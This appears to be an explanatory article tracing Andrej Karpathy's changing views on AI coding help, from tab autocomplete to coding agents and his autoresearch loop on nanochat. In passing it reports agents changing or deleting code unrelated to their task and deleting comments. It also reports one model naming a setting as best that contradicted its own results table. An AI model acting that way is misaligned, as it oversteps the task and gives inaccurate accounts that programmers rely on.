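# Karpathy's spectrum of AI coding help, from autocomplete to full agents

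## What are the modes of AI coding help, and how did Karpathy rank them in 2025?

AI coding tools run on large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks trained first to predict text, including code, and then to carry out tasks. The tools range from autocomplete, which finishes the line a programmer is typing, to agents, which take a goal and work through a whole project until they judge the goal met. One influential ranking of these tools comes from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. In October 2025 he preferred autocomplete for his own unusual code, but within about three months he had reversed most of that judgement.

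Karpathy was a founding member of OpenAI, directed AI at Tesla, and taught a Stanford course on computer vision that many researchers learned from. Programmers listen to him partly because he publishes small, readable programs that show how neural networks work. He had more than 1.3 million followers on X in 2025, according to Turing Post's *FOD#117*. He made all the statements below before he joined Anthropic, which sells a coding agent, in May 2026.

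Completion is the oldest of the tools. According to the review *Vibe Coding* (2026), Tabnine offered it from around 2018 using statistics on short sequences of code, and its rival Kite had about 500,000 users on its free tier when it closed in November 2022. Those systems could guess the next word or symbol but could not write several lines of new logic. In July 2021 OpenAI published Codex, a version of GPT-3 with further training on 159 gigabytes of Python, which solved 28.8% of 164 test problems at the first attempt. GitHub Copilot, which ran on Codex, had been released as a preview the month before. OpenAI later reused the name Codex for a coding agent, which is what Karpathy meant by Codex in his 2025 remarks. By 2025, according to the survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), Copilot offered completions, chat and an agent mode in one product.

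### One function, five ways

Suppose an online shop keeps its price calculations in one file, and a programmer wants to add a function that returns the total for a basket, including tax.

With tab autocomplete, the programmer goes to the right place in the file, begins to type, and presses Tab to accept the model's suggestion. *How Andrej Karpathy's LLM Workflow is Redefining Developer Productivity* (Madan, 2025) gives an example in which the programmer types `def calculate_` and the model proposes `calculate_total_price(items, tax_rate):`. The model works from the code around the cursor, sometimes with pieces of other files that the editor adds. Its only statement of the goal is what the programmer has already typed. It suggests one or a few lines at a time, which the programmer reads immediately and must check for errors. Some errors aren't visible in so few lines. For example, if the shop's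 prices already include tax, nothing in the suggestion above shows it.

When editing a highlighted passage, the programmer selects existing code and types an instruction to change it. For example, they might select the lines in a checkout routine that add up the basket and ask the model to move them into their own function. The model receives the selection, the instruction and some of the surrounding file, and returns a replacement, which the editor shows as a diff, a listing of old lines against new ones. The change is usually about as long as the selection, so it is quick to review. But the diff covers only that passage, so it won't show a routine elsewhere that relied on the old lines.

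With chat assistance, the programmer describes the function in a message outside the file and pastes in whatever code seems relevant. The model answers with a complete function, an explanation or several alternatives. In the plainest form of chat, the model has access only to the pasted text, so a typical mistake is a function that works by itself but clashes with the conventions of a file the programmer left out. Nothing reaches the project until the programmer copies it there, which gives them a chance to check it first, though a hurried person can skip this.

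A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, needs little more than the goal. The model searches the project, opens files that look relevant, writes the function, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again until it judges the task done. It sees only the parts of the project it opens, and in *Coding Workflow August 2025*, the programmer lennxa (2025) complained that agents waste their models' ability by reading files in little chunks. A programmer supervising the agent watches the steps, interrupts when one goes wrong and reads the diff at the end, which may run to a hundred lines across several files. The model sees crashes and failed tests and can often fix them, but the programmer has to find the misunderstandings. For example, if the model wrongly leaves delivery out of "total" in both the function and its tests, every test still passes.

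An agent can also run the same loop with nobody watching. The programmer turns off permission requests, a setting nicknamed "YOLO mode", and comes back to one or many finished changes. Nobody checks any of the code until all of it is written. If the tests miss an error, a reviewer has to catch it, and if nobody reviews the code, the error can reach customers, for example as a wrong bill. Salvatore Sanfilippo, a programmer who recommended LLMs for much of his work, warned in July 2025 that models left alone with nontrivial goals "tend to produce fragile code bases that are larger than needed" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

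### From vibe coding to the August ranking

Karpathy's best-known remark of 2025 comes from a February post, in which he coined the term "vibe coding" for a way of working where one can "forget that the code even exists". He spoke his requests aloud to Composer, a feature of the code editor Cursor, and asked for small changes such as halving the padding on a sidebar. He pressed "Accept All" every time and no longer read the diffs. According to the text of the post on Quotewise, he pasted error messages back without comment, which usually fixed them.

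Vibe coding means not reading the code the AI writes, regardless of how autonomously the AI works. The requests in Karpathy's post were small, and he was present for each one. A programmer who left an agent alone overnight and then read every line of the result would be giving it a good deal of autonomy without vibe coding. The term lost this meaning almost at once. By March Willison was complaining that people applied it to any use of an LLM for code. *Statistical Parsing for Logical Information Retrieval* (2026) also uses it loosely, citing Karpathy's term for a process in which a person evaluated each grammar rule that the model drafted. Karpathy replied to Willison that he rarely went "full out vibe coding". He had done so for an iPhone app the night before, but more often he still looked at the code and added complexity slowly.

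In April, Karpathy described the slower routine he followed for code he "actually and professionally" cared about. Grady (2025) quotes it at length in *Coding with LLMs*. Karpathy first put everything relevant into the model's context (the text it can draw on for its answer), which for a small project could be every file. He then described the next single change and asked for a few possible approaches with their pros and cons, but no code yet, because the model's judgement was "not always great". He picked one approach and asked for a first draft. He reviewed the draft with the documentation for any unfamiliar function open in another window, asked the model questions, and sometimes went back to try a different approach. After the review, he tested the change, saved it to the project's history and asked what to do next. He described the model as an over-eager "junior intern savant" with encyclopedic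 knowledge and little taste, and he wanted it on a "very tight leash".

This is an unusual form of chat assistance, because the model is given the whole project to read but may change very little of it. How much a model can see and how much it does before a check are separate choices, so a tool's place on the range from autocomplete to agents doesn't describe both.

Karpathy's talk at the start-up accelerator Y Combinator on 17 June dealt with the second of those choices. According to Hugging Face's *What's Software 3.0?* (2025), its main scheme sorts software into code that people write, neural networks that people train, and prompts in plain language. In *Andrej Karpathy: Software is Changing (Again)*, Karpathy says that builders have to decide which kind suits a given function and may later move it from one to another. The "autonomy slider" from the same talk applies similar thinking to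 a single tool. It is a control that sets how much of the work the AI does before a person checks it. Cursor's settings range from Tab, through a keyboard command for highlighted passages, to chat and an agent. It makes sense to keep the steps short where a mistake would be serious or hard to spot, and to lengthen them where the work is routine and good tests exist.

By early August Karpathy thought that the models had begun to favour the long steps by default. Smol AI's *Special RL is all you need?* reports his remark that they were becoming "a little too agentic", which he blamed on the pursuit of benchmark scores. According to Turing Post, he complained that a model would reason for minutes and search through a whole repository (the stored collection of a project's files) when he wanted a quick glance, and that he had no good way to tell it which he wanted.

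His fullest ranking followed on 24 August, in a post that described several tools in layers. Tab completion in Cursor came first and made up about 75% of his AI assistance, by Madan's account. This figure is Karpathy's own estimate of the share of help he took from models, so it is a poor guide to his working hours or to how much of the finished code came from a model. He preferred to show the model what he wanted by starting to write it in the right place, but the suggestions often annoyed him, so he kept switching them off and on.

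Karpathy placed the highlighted edit above autocomplete, and Claude Code or Codex above that. He ran these agents beside the editor for larger pieces that were easy to specify in a prompt. They helped him in languages he knew less well. They also made throwaway code practical, since he could have an agent write a thousand lines to track down one bug, then delete them. He supervised the agents and advised being ready to press Escape. They tended to overcomplicate things, repeat code that belonged in a shared function and add unnecessary error handling, so their code almost always needed a clean-up pass.

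The last layer was GPT-5 Pro, a slow, powerful OpenAI model that Karpathy kept for the hardest problems. He described cases where he had been stuck for ten minutes on a bug that neither autocomplete nor the agent could fix, and GPT-5 Pro, given the whole context, found the cause after another ten. He also used it for literature reviews and advice on tidying up a design.

The first three layers follow the autonomy slider, but the fourth, GPT-5 Pro, has less autonomy than Claude Code because Karpathy used it as a chat tool. He pasted in his entire repository and asked questions, as he told Dwarkesh Patel that October in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, and the model edited no files. It came last in August because he took difficult problems to it.

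In the post, Karpathy orders the tools by autonomy and separately judges which tool suits which task. The 75% measures how often he reached for autocomplete. It can't show which tool was worth the most to him, since a completion might save a few seconds while help with a well-hidden bug might save an afternoon. He would use an agent rather than autocomplete for a routine in an unfamiliar language, even though autocomplete supplied most of his help overall.

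### Three classes of programmer and two kinds of agent

On the podcast Karpathy simplified the scheme to three groups of people. Some reject LLMs and write everything from scratch, which he thought was probably no longer the right choice. Some, including Karpathy, still write a good deal by hand and let autocomplete fill in the rest, remaining "very much the architect" of the code. The others type a request and let the model write the code. "For now, autocomplete is my sweet spot," he told Patel, adding that he would use an agent for some types of code. They were discussing nanochat, a program of about 8,000 lines for training a small ChatGPT-like model. He had just released it and had found agents of little use in writing it.

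The three classes are cruder than the August layers. They omit highlighted edits and chat, and they put "vibe coding" and "agents" in the same class, although in August Karpathy ran agents while ready to interrupt them with the Escape key. A programmer who gives an agent one well-specified change and reads the whole diff doesn't clearly fit any of the three. The classes also describe habits better than people, since Karpathy himself moved between them within a single project. He said he had "partially vibe-coded" a report in nanochat, where a mistake would do little harm.

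In the same interview, Karpathy made the much-repeated prediction that this would be the "decade of agents", not the year of them. He had also used the phrase in the June talk, where he urged keeping people in the loop, according to the interview archive page *Andrej Karpathy* (2025). When Patel asked what would take so long, Karpathy compared an agent to "almost like an employee or an intern that you would hire". Such a worker would have to remember what people told it, handle more than text and operate a computer, and the models of 2025 fell short on all of these. He based the ten-year estimate on intuition from about 15 years of watching predictions in the field turn out well or badly. He thought the problems were solvable but difficult, and a decade felt about right.

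Willison (2025) pointed out the next day that he used the word "agent" differently, to mean a model that runs tools in a loop. He said coding agents that did this very well were "here already", and the day before he had accepted 2025 as the year of agents. He agreed that a replacement for a human worker, one that keeps learning on the job, would not arrive in 2025. The two men differed less about the technology than the headline suggests. In his first answer, Karpathy had described Claude and Codex as early agents that were "extremely impressive" and that he used every day.

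Karpathy did mix the two senses of "agent", though. He asked when anyone would prefer "an agent like Claude or Codex" to an employee, holding an existing coding tool to the standard of a hired worker. In his April routine, the intern was a figure of speech for a model that needs close watching, but in October he considered whether one would actually hire it, and he thought not. His complaint about nanochat concerned agents in Willison's sense, tools that edit files and run commands. Better tools could make that complaint outdated within months without changing the ten-year estimate for the hired worker.

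## Why did Karpathy prefer autocomplete to agents for new code?

Nanochat covers every stage of building a small chatbot, from splitting text into pieces to serving the model on a web page. In *nanochat*, Willison (2025) put the cost of a basic version at about $100, for four hours on a rented machine with eight GPUs. According to its GitHub page, nanochat was to become the final project of a course by Eureka Labs, Karpathy's education company. Students would read the code, so it had to be clean as well as correct.

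Karpathy wrote it over a bit more than a month. When he released it in October 2025, someone on X asked how much he had written by hand. He replied that it was "basically entirely hand-written (with tab autocomplete)", in a post that a user copied to the forum Hacker News. He had tried Claude and Codex agents a few times and found them "net unhelpful", possibly because the repository was "too far off the data distribution", meaning too unlike the code the models had learned from. One forum user joked that this must be why the models had always been useless to them too. The joke has a point, since people can use this explanation to excuse any failure unless someone says what was unusual about the code. Patel asked Karpathy for an example on the podcast a few days later.

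### Eight GPUs and one average

Karpathy's example concerned how nanochat trains on eight GPUs at once. Training a neural network means repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. In each round, every GPU takes a different batch of text and computes a gradient, which gives how far and in which direction to change each parameter to reduce the error on that batch. The GPUs then have to average their gradients, because otherwise each would change its copy of the network differently.

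PyTorch, the software library that nanochat uses, has a standard tool for this called Distributed Data Parallel (DDP). The programmer wraps the network in DDP, which automatically starts averaging the gradients while the GPUs are still computing. Karpathy left DDP out and put the averaging inside the optimizer, the part of the program that changes the parameters. In a copy of one optimizer file on Hugging Face, each GPU receives the averaged gradient for its own eighth of the parameters, updates that eighth and sends the result to the others. This saves memory because in ordinary data parallelism every GPU stores all of the optimizer's records, as NVIDIA's *Layer-wise distributed optimizer* explains.

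The models kept trying to bring DDP back. "They couldn't get past that," Karpathy told Patel. If an agent had added DDP and left the custom routine in place, the GPUs would have averaged the gradients twice. The second average would have changed nothing, because the eight gradients would already have been identical, so the network would have trained correctly and a test of the results would have passed. The harm would have been extra traffic between the GPUs and a redundant mechanism for students to puzzle over.

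Karpathy repeated some of his complaints from August, including that the models cluttered the code and added unnecessary error handling. This time they added try-catch statements, which intercept an error so that the program can carry on. These suit a shop's website, but Karpathy didn't need them because his code relied on assumptions he was comfortable with. The models also disrupted the code's style and called deprecated functions, which a library's makers advise programmers to stop using. He could clean all this up, but he found the agents "not net useful" once he counted that work.

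Using a deprecated function is a fault in almost any program, but the try-catch statements were a fault mainly because nanochat is a teaching program. A company might have asked for them. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz presumed that Karpathy has unusually high standards for code and works on problems that are unusually hard for models.

Karpathy's account is also thin evidence, more useful for its reasons than as a measurement. It rests on one expert's memory of a few attempts on one project, with the models of autumn 2025. He gave Patel no timings and no count of the attempts, and a trial that year by the research organisation METR had found that programmers can badly misjudge how much time AI saves them.

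### Code unlike the training data

Karpathy's main explanation was that the models had "too much memory" of the usual ways of doing things. They wrote boilerplate (routine code that programs repeat with small changes) well because the internet is full of it, but they were "not very good at code that has never been written before".

That last phrase is too strong for his own example. The optimizer file's header credits modded-nanogpt, an existing project from which Karpathy had borrowed the code. The technique may well have appeared in the models' training data, only far less often than DDP. Patel raised a similar objection on the podcast. He pointed out that the refinements in nanochat had appeared in papers and perhaps in other repositories, and asked why a model couldn't add one such as RoPE, a published method for giving a network the order of its input. "They know, but they don't fully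 know," Karpathy answered. The models had some knowledge of each technique but couldn't fit it to the assumptions of this repository.

This claim is narrower than the one about code nobody has written, and more believable. Mowshowitz had also noticed that models repeatedly make the same wrong change because it matches their predictions. Predicting DDP is reasonable, since hardly anyone writes a replacement for it, but telling the model about the exception doesn't override the prediction.

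Karpathy's account of how models remember makes the failure harder to explain. Earlier in the interview he called what a model learns in training a "hazy recollection", and compared the text in its context to working memory, which it can use directly. An agent with the optimizer file in its context should therefore have been able to work from it. Perhaps the agents hadn't opened the right file, or perhaps they had and still followed habits from training; Karpathy didn't say. When he pasted the whole repository into GPT-5 Pro, he often got answers that were "surprisingly good" by the standards of a year earlier. This suggests that having all the code in context helped, though GPT-5 Pro was also the strongest model he used and only had to answer questions.

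He suspected that models might do better with less knowledge, if researchers could strip them down to a "cognitive core" that kept the problem-solving and lost much of the memorised detail. Mowshowitz doubted this because he thought knowledge was hard to separate from intelligence. The DDP example fits either view, because a model could overcome the habit if it had memorised less about DDP or if it paid more attention to the file it was editing.

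### Pointing instead of describing

A wrong autocomplete suggestion is easier to catch and fix than an agent's mistake. Both tools use the same kind of model, so both should make mistakes on unfamiliar code, and that unfamiliarity can't be the whole reason Karpathy preferred autocomplete. He accepted that its suggestions were sometimes wrong and edited them. Fixing a bad completion takes a glance and a few keystrokes, whereas an agent that makes the same mistake may build further code on it before anyone looks.

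Karpathy also repeated his August point that he could show the model what he wanted by starting to write it in the right place. He called this a "very high information bandwidth" way to specify code, whereas describing it in English was "too much typing". The cursor's position shows which function the new line belongs to, which variables are available and what the code has just done. The first letters then rule out most other possibilities. With the cursor inside the optimizer, just below a line that averages the gradients, a suggestion to wrap the whole network in DDP would hardly fit. In an English request, he would have to mention the custom routine and explain that it should stay.

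Mowshowitz had a similar experience when writing prose. By the time he had worked out how to get a model to do a task, he might as well have done it himself, but Gmail's completions were good enough to be worth looking at.

The argument holds when a programmer is writing a short piece of code whose details matter and already knows roughly what it should be. It gets weaker as the code gets longer, because a few letters can't specify the thousand lines of throwaway debugging code for which Karpathy had recommended agents in August. It also fails when the programmer doesn't know how the line should begin, as happens in an unfamiliar language. The argument doesn't depend on the code being novel, so an expert could prefer autocomplete even for ordinary code if the details mattered.

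### Code the author has to understand

Karpathy was answering a question about how other people should study nanochat when he told Patel, "If I can't build it, I don't understand it," a thought he attributed to the physicist Richard Feynman. He said that building something from scratch exposes gaps that a person didn't know they had. He advised people to put the finished code on one monitor and rebuild it on the other, without copying and pasting. He was not explaining why he had written nanochat by hand. He wasn't sure he had learned anything from the project himself, because he already had in mind how to build it.

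He came closer to applying the argument to his own work in a long post on X after the podcast. Fortune (2025) quotes him as writing that he wanted to "learn along the way and become better as a programmer", not to receive "mountains of code that I'm told works". This objection would still apply if the models improved greatly, because an agent that silently wrote perfect code would teach its user very little. Karpathy kept to the principle after he changed his mind about agents, saying in a 2026 talk that "you can't outsource your understanding" (Dubach, *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*).

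But a programmer can also understand a program by studying an agent's code line by line, though it is easy to skim. Typing code doesn't guarantee understanding it, either. In the borrowed optimizer file, for example, someone asks in a comment whether one of the lines is a bug. The argument is a good reason to read code closely and to write some of it by hand while learning, but a weaker reason for an expert to write all of it by hand.

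### Where Karpathy let the models write more

Karpathy made two exceptions in nanochat. One was the partly vibe-coded report, which the program generates with code that is close to boilerplate.

The other was the tokenizer, the component that splits text into the units a language model reads. Its training procedure starts with the 256 possible values of a byte and repeatedly merges the most common pair of neighbouring units into a new unit until the vocabulary is large enough. Karpathy had a Python version that he fully understood, but he wanted a faster one in Rust, a language he was fairly new to, and let the models write some of it. He felt safer doing this because there was plenty of Rust code for the models to have learned from and he had tests.

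He later released the tokenizer separately, and the tests published with it, in docs.rs' *rustbpe 0.1.0*, show how such a check works. They compare the Rust version with a slow Python version, a faster Python version and one from the company Hugging Face. All four should make the same merges and split text the same way. If two pairs are equally common, correct versions can disagree, so the test prints a warning. In a note with this release, Karpathy says that he had "significant help" from ChatGPT and from Claude Code with Opus 4.5, a model released after the podcast. The equality tests passed as far as he knew, but he apologises in case some of the Rust is badly arranged, which the tests can't catch because they compare only what the programs produce.

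### Novelty or the lack of a check?

Agents may have failed where the code was unusual, or where Karpathy had no quick way to check their work. The tokenizer fits both explanations, because it had a well-known algorithm, a common language and an exact test. The gradient routine also fits both, because it was unusual and a test of the results would have missed a redundant DDP wrapper. The code for the report is slight evidence for the first explanation, since Karpathy mentioned no tests for it and was satisfied anyway, but he also cared less about errors there.

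A better comparison would involve unusual code whose results can be checked reliably. Willison reports that a developer of the Ladybird web browser later used Claude Code and Codex to move its JavaScript engine from C++ to Rust. The developer steered the agents with hundreds of small prompts and required identical output from the old and new versions. Moving about 25,000 lines took two weeks instead of several months. The code was specific to Ladybird, so this suggests that a reference version and good tests can make up for some of an agent's unfamiliarity with code. But programmers have written many JavaScript engines, and the developer's constant steering may have mattered as much as the tests. A closer match is Autoresearch, Karpathy's 2026 program in which an agent tries changes to nanochat's training code and keeps those that improve a score. It also used newer models, so we can't tell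 from it how the agents of October 2025 would have performed if given the same score to improve.

Novelty best explains the particular mistake, since a model that had seen DDP many times would tend to suggest it. Karpathy's ability to check a model's code better explains when he could use it despite such mistakes. He could accept Rust he might not have written well himself because comparing it with the Python version would expose a wrong result, but he had to read a function himself to see that it was bloated.

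In November Karpathy put more weight on checking, writing in a post quoted by Willison (2025) that verifiability was the "most predictive feature" of what neural networks would come to do well. He meant checks during training. A model can practise a task if it can start again, make many attempts and receive an automatic score for each. O'Reilly, the technology publisher, welcomed the idea but warned that verification might prove harder than training the models. Code seems easy to check because a computer can run it against tests, but code can pass them without being short or suiting a repository whose author has thrown out the standard tool. If Karpathy's account is right, models could become very good at making programs work while still writing the clutter he complained about.

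### "It's slop"

The most widely repeated remark came in the same part of the interview. Karpathy said the industry was "trying to pretend like this is amazing, and it's not. It's slop." Listeners disagreed about what he was calling slop. The podcast host John Coogan took him to mean the code that the best models produced, while Wiblin later wrote that he had meant the agents themselves. In the *Fortune* article *Did an OpenAI cofounder just pop the AI bubble?*, Roytburg (2025) quoted a chief executive who thought that if this interview didn't burst the bubble, nothing would.

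Moments later, Karpathy also said, "The models are amazing. They still need a lot of work." He was probably objecting to the industry's suggestion that programmers could already hand the whole job over. His post on X supports this reading, since he complained there that the industry "lives in a future" where autonomous systems write all the code and "humans are useless", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Andrej Karpathy Says AI Agents Are Not There Yet*. He warned that if the industry did this badly, the result could be "mountains of slop accumulating across software" and more security holes. He wanted tools that made fewer assumptions and consulted him when unsure, so an agent that asked about DDP once and then followed his answer would have met much of his complaint.

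### From nanochat to AI timelines

Patel applied this to forecasts of very rapid AI progress. Many of them rely on AI taking over AI research, with thousands of copies of a model looking for improvements to the next one. People see Claude Code build an entire ordinary application and imagine the same ability at work inside OpenAI or Google DeepMind. But if models are worst at code that nobody has written before, and AI research consists largely of such code, AI should take over that research later than these forecasts predict. Karpathy agreed, and said this was why his timelines were "a bit longer".

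Nanochat is weaker evidence for this than it seems. Karpathy was assembling known methods, and part of the optimizer was borrowed. One could argue that models that fail at rearranging known ideas will do even worse with new ones. But many of the failures he described were matters of clarity and style, and a laboratory might accept ugly code if it produced a better model. Research also includes plenty of routine programming, and a laboratory can often measure whether a change helped, while nanochat's style had no such check. Mowshowitz accepted the difficulties as evidence for longer timelines. He thought that answering questions and helping with debugging could still speed up AI research a good deal, but not enough to make its progress self-reinforcing.

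Patel also suggested that autocomplete was the same kind of tool as compilers and better programming languages, which had made programmers more productive without causing an explosion of progress. Karpathy found it hard to separate such tools from AI. He saw both as part of one long process in which people do less and less of the low-level work.

"A bit longer" meant about ten years to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Karpathy defined as a system that can do any economically valuable task at least as well as a person. In his post, he called this estimate five to ten times more pessimistic than the talk at a San Francisco AI house party, but optimistic compared with the views of the growing number of AI sceptics. Mowshowitz calculated that this implied the party guests expected AGI in one or two years. Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, found it strange that "one decade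 away" had become the anti-hype position, since ten years might not be enough time to prepare.

The inference also holds only if the weakness lasts. Karpathy told Patel that much of what he was criticising "continues to improve", and two months later he reversed his view of the agents. But Wiblin reviewed the signs of faster progress in 2026 and found them less decisive than they first looked, because models still struggled with complex real-world tasks.

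## What changed Karpathy's mind after December 2025?

Karpathy says he changed his mind because the models got better. In December 2025, he said, coding agents became able to complete long tasks, and within weeks he had handed them most of his programming. His strongest evidence came in March 2026, when an agent sped up the training of nanochat, the code base that had prompted his October complaint. But that agent had a numerical score to improve, and no such score existed for the clean, readable code he had wanted in October.

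### From 20% agents to 80%

On 26 December Karpathy wrote on X that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer", according to the Business Insider article *The guy who coined 'vibe coding'*. He thought he could be ten times more powerful if he properly combined the tools of the past year, and failing to do so felt like a "skill issue". Ramblings of Software Craftsman's *Karpathy* (2026) reproduces the post, which lists subagents, memory, permissions and plugins among those tools. At this point he blamed his own technique at least as much as he credited new models.

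In notes dated 26 January, summarised in *LLM Coding Notes* (2026), Karpathy estimated that in November he had done 80% of his coding by hand and with autocomplete and left 20% to agents. In December agents did 80%, and he spent the other 20% on edits and touch-ups. He called this the biggest change to how he worked in about 20 years of programming. The figures are rough, and they combine autocomplete with typing, so they don't show how much his use of autocomplete had fallen since August.

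In late February, Karpathy wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since", though with "a number of asterisks" (quoted in Willison, 2026). He credited the models' higher quality, their coherence over long tasks and their tenacity. The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work* reports his example, a dashboard for analysing video. He described it in English, and the agent built it in 30 minutes, solving the problems it met. He said this would have taken him a weekend three months earlier. The article links his change of mind to two model releases that winter, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and what it calls Codex 5.2.

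Karpathy's descriptions of the older agents aren't quite consistent. In October he called them extremely impressive and said he used them every day, though not for nanochat. In February he wrote that they "basically didn't work", and in an interview that spring, according to Dubach, he said they had been "kind of helpful". The last description seems closest to what he said at the time, and it makes his reversal somewhat smaller than the February post suggests. His account of his new habit varied too. In March he told the podcast *No Priors*, according to a transcript on Versolexis, that he had probably not typed a line of code since December. That fits the 20% of edits in his January notes only if agents were making many of those edits as well.

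### The faults that remained

Karpathy's January notes also list many complaints about the models. They no longer made simple syntax errors, but they made the conceptual mistakes of a "slightly sloppy, hasty junior dev", as The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* quotes him. They made assumptions on the programmer's behalf and built on them without checking. They didn't ask for clarification, point out contradictions in a request, explain trade-offs or object to bad ideas. They sometimes changed or deleted code they didn't understand, even when it was unrelated to the task. They also left dead code behind and might write 1,000 lines where 100 would do, then shorten the code as soon as he objected.

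Much of this repeats what he had said in August and October. Agents still cluttered his code, but he now thought they were worth using anyway. They kept trying when a person would have given up, and they let him attempt projects that had not been worth his time or had needed skills he lacked. He thought this wider range mattered more than any gain in speed. He also noticed that he was slowly getting worse at writing code by hand.

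He advised keeping an agent on one side of the screen and a large code editor on the other, and watching any important code "like a hawk". He also recommended giving the agent a test of success instead of step-by-step orders. For example, it could first write a slow algorithm that was obviously correct, then speed it up while keeping the output the same. He had already checked the Rust tokenizer in much the same way.

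In early February, a year after coining "vibe coding", he proposed the name "agentic engineering" for professional work in which agents write the code and a person directs them and checks their work. Unlike a vibe coder, an agentic engineer is still responsible for the quality of the code.

### None, tab, agent, parallel agents, teams

On 27 February Karpathy revised the spectrum while commenting on a chart from Michael Truell, the head of Cursor, that compared users' requests for tab completions with their requests to agents. He wrote that the best way of working moves over time from no AI to tab completion, then to one agent, several agents in parallel and perhaps teams of agents. He said that moving too slowly wastes the tools' potential, while moving too fast creates more chaos than useful work. He advised spending 80% of one's time in a set-up that already works and 20% trying the next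 step up.

Blockchain.News' *Cursor Usage Shift* (2026) credits both the five steps and the 80/20 advice to Truell in one paragraph, but credits the advice to Karpathy in another. Both are almost certainly Karpathy's. Truell's own essay, as summarised in daily.dev's *The third era of AI software development*, describes three eras: autocomplete, agents that answer one prompt at a time, and agents that work alone in the cloud for longer periods. A talk listed by AI Engineer (2026) also credits Karpathy with the progression from tab to agents.

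In February, Karpathy changed more than the top steps of his August ranking. Instead of choosing between several tools by task, he described a single best set-up at any given time, which moves up as the models improve. This is simpler, but it leaves out the possibility that unusual code still calls for a lower step. It also gives no fixed test for when to move up, so in practice a programmer would have to use the weekly fifth spent on experiments to see whether the next step saves more work than it creates.

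### Practising on code that software can check

Karpathy's explanation for the models' progress is reinforcement learning with automatic checks, which he described in a review of 2025 quoted by Willison (2025) as the major new stage in training. For coding, it works roughly like this:

1. The model receives a task, such as a repository with a bug, and makes several separate attempts at it. In each one it can read files, edit them and run commands.
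2. A program runs tests on the result of each attempt.
3. An attempt that passes earns a reward of 1, and one that fails earns 0.
4. The training software adjusts the model's parameters so that the choices made in the successful attempts become more likely and those in the failed attempts less likely.

In one common method, the size of the adjustment depends on the attempt's reward minus the average reward for that task. If two of eight attempts pass, the average is 0.25, so each success counts for +0.75 and each failure for −0.25. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. The lab repeats this over many tasks, and nobody has to read the attempts.

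The method could well produce the tenacity that Karpathy admired, because a model that reads the error message and tries again will pass more often than one that stops. It also does nothing to discourage clutter, since a passing solution scores a 1 whether it has 100 lines or 1,000. On *No Priors*, Karpathy said that models still struggled with things that are harder to check, such as working out what a user had in mind and when to ask. He added that they could work on a program for hours but, when asked for a joke, still told the one from three or four years before about atoms making everything up.

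This explanation accounts for the direction of progress better than its timing, since laboratories had been training models this way throughout 2025. Small gains in reliability add up over a long task, which may help explain the timing. If a task takes 20 steps and any wrong step ruins it, an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes 36% of such tasks, while an agent with 99% accuracy per step finishes 82%. Real agents can recover from mistakes, but the example shows how steady improvement could feel like the "threshold of coherence" that Karpathy thought the models had crossed. Better tools around the models and his own practice with them probably helped too.

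### An agent that tunes nanochat

In early February, two months after his habits had changed, Karpathy still couldn't get agents to improve nanochat by themselves. According to gu-log's *Karpathy's Honest Take* (2026), a researcher called Yuchen Jin had left two models working overnight to speed up its training. Opus 4.6 cut the training time by 1.7%, from 174.42 to 171.40 minutes, through several small changes. Codex 5.3 produced some interesting ideas, but its version trained a worse model. Karpathy replied that he had "tried to use it this way and basically failed."

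For example, some compiler settings make training 1% faster but add 30 minutes of preparation, and he didn't trust a model to notice. Nanochat also converts numbers to a more precise format before measuring the error. Deleting the conversion saves time and memory, but only a controlled experiment can show whether it does harm. Opus also deleted his comments, broke style rules that it could recite when asked, and once named 12 as the best value for a setting when 20 did best in its own table of results. He had tried fully automatic experiments twice without success and had ideas for a third attempt. He also tried organising agents into a research team. Rhodes reports in *Karpathy's multi-agent research org experiment* that the agents carried out experiments well but had poor ideas for them.

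In March he released autoresearch, which gives an agent much less freedom. Karpathy (2026) explains in *autoresearch* that the agent may edit one file, which holds the network, the optimizer and the training loop. It makes a change, trains a small model for exactly five minutes and checks the score. If the score improves, it keeps the change and builds on it; otherwise it discards the change and tries another. This allows about 12 experiments an hour. The person writes only the instructions, in a separate text file.

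The score is how many bits per byte the trained model would need to encode text it has not seen. If the model gives the next piece of text a probability *p*, encoding that piece takes −log₂ *p* bits, so better predictions need fewer bits. A harmful loss of precision, one of Karpathy's February worries, would show up in the score. The slow compiler settings wouldn't show up in the score by itself, because the five minutes exclude compilation.

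Karpathy ran the method on a 12-layer version of nanochat for two days. The agent tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that helped (Kahn, 2026, *‘The Karpathy Loop’*). That success rate, about one in 35, would be impractical if a person had to review every attempt, but here a program rejected the changes that didn't help. Some of the useful changes corrected Karpathy's own oversights. He had forgotten to apply weight decay, which keeps parameters from growing too large, to one part of the network, and he hadn't fully tuned how long the optimizer remembers past gradients. The improvements surprised him because he had two decades of experience and thought the code was already well tuned.

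Latent Space's *Autoresearch* (2026) reports that the 20 changes also worked together on a 24-layer model. That wasn't guaranteed, because a change can help a small model in its first five minutes of training and do nothing for a larger one. The larger test used a different measure, "time to GPT-2", which is how long eight H100 GPUs need to train a model that beats OpenAI's GPT-2 of 2019 on a set of benchmarks. The record fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80, and a second round brought it to 1.65, a total reduction of about 22 minutes, or 18%.

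The leaderboards on nanochat's GitHub page and in RepoPilot's *karpathy/nanochat* (2026) put this in proportion.

| Date in 2026 | Hours to match GPT-2 | Main change | Minutes saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 January | 3.04 | Starting point | – |
| 2 February | 2.91 | Less precise, faster arithmetic | 8 |
| 5 February | 2.76 | Larger batches of text | 9 |
| 4 March | 2.02 | New training dataset | 44 |
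| By 9 March | 1.80 | Autoresearch, first round | 13 |
| 14 March | 1.65 | Autoresearch, second round | 9 |

The new dataset, credited to Karpathy and another contributor, saved twice as much time as both rounds of autoresearch. An agent following the published rules could not have found the dataset, because those rules allow it to edit only one file, and the data is outside that file.

Opus 4.6 was already available in February, when Karpathy reported his failures. Better models may have been necessary for autoresearch, but much of the improvement from February to March probably came from the narrower task and the reliable score.

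### Tuning or research?

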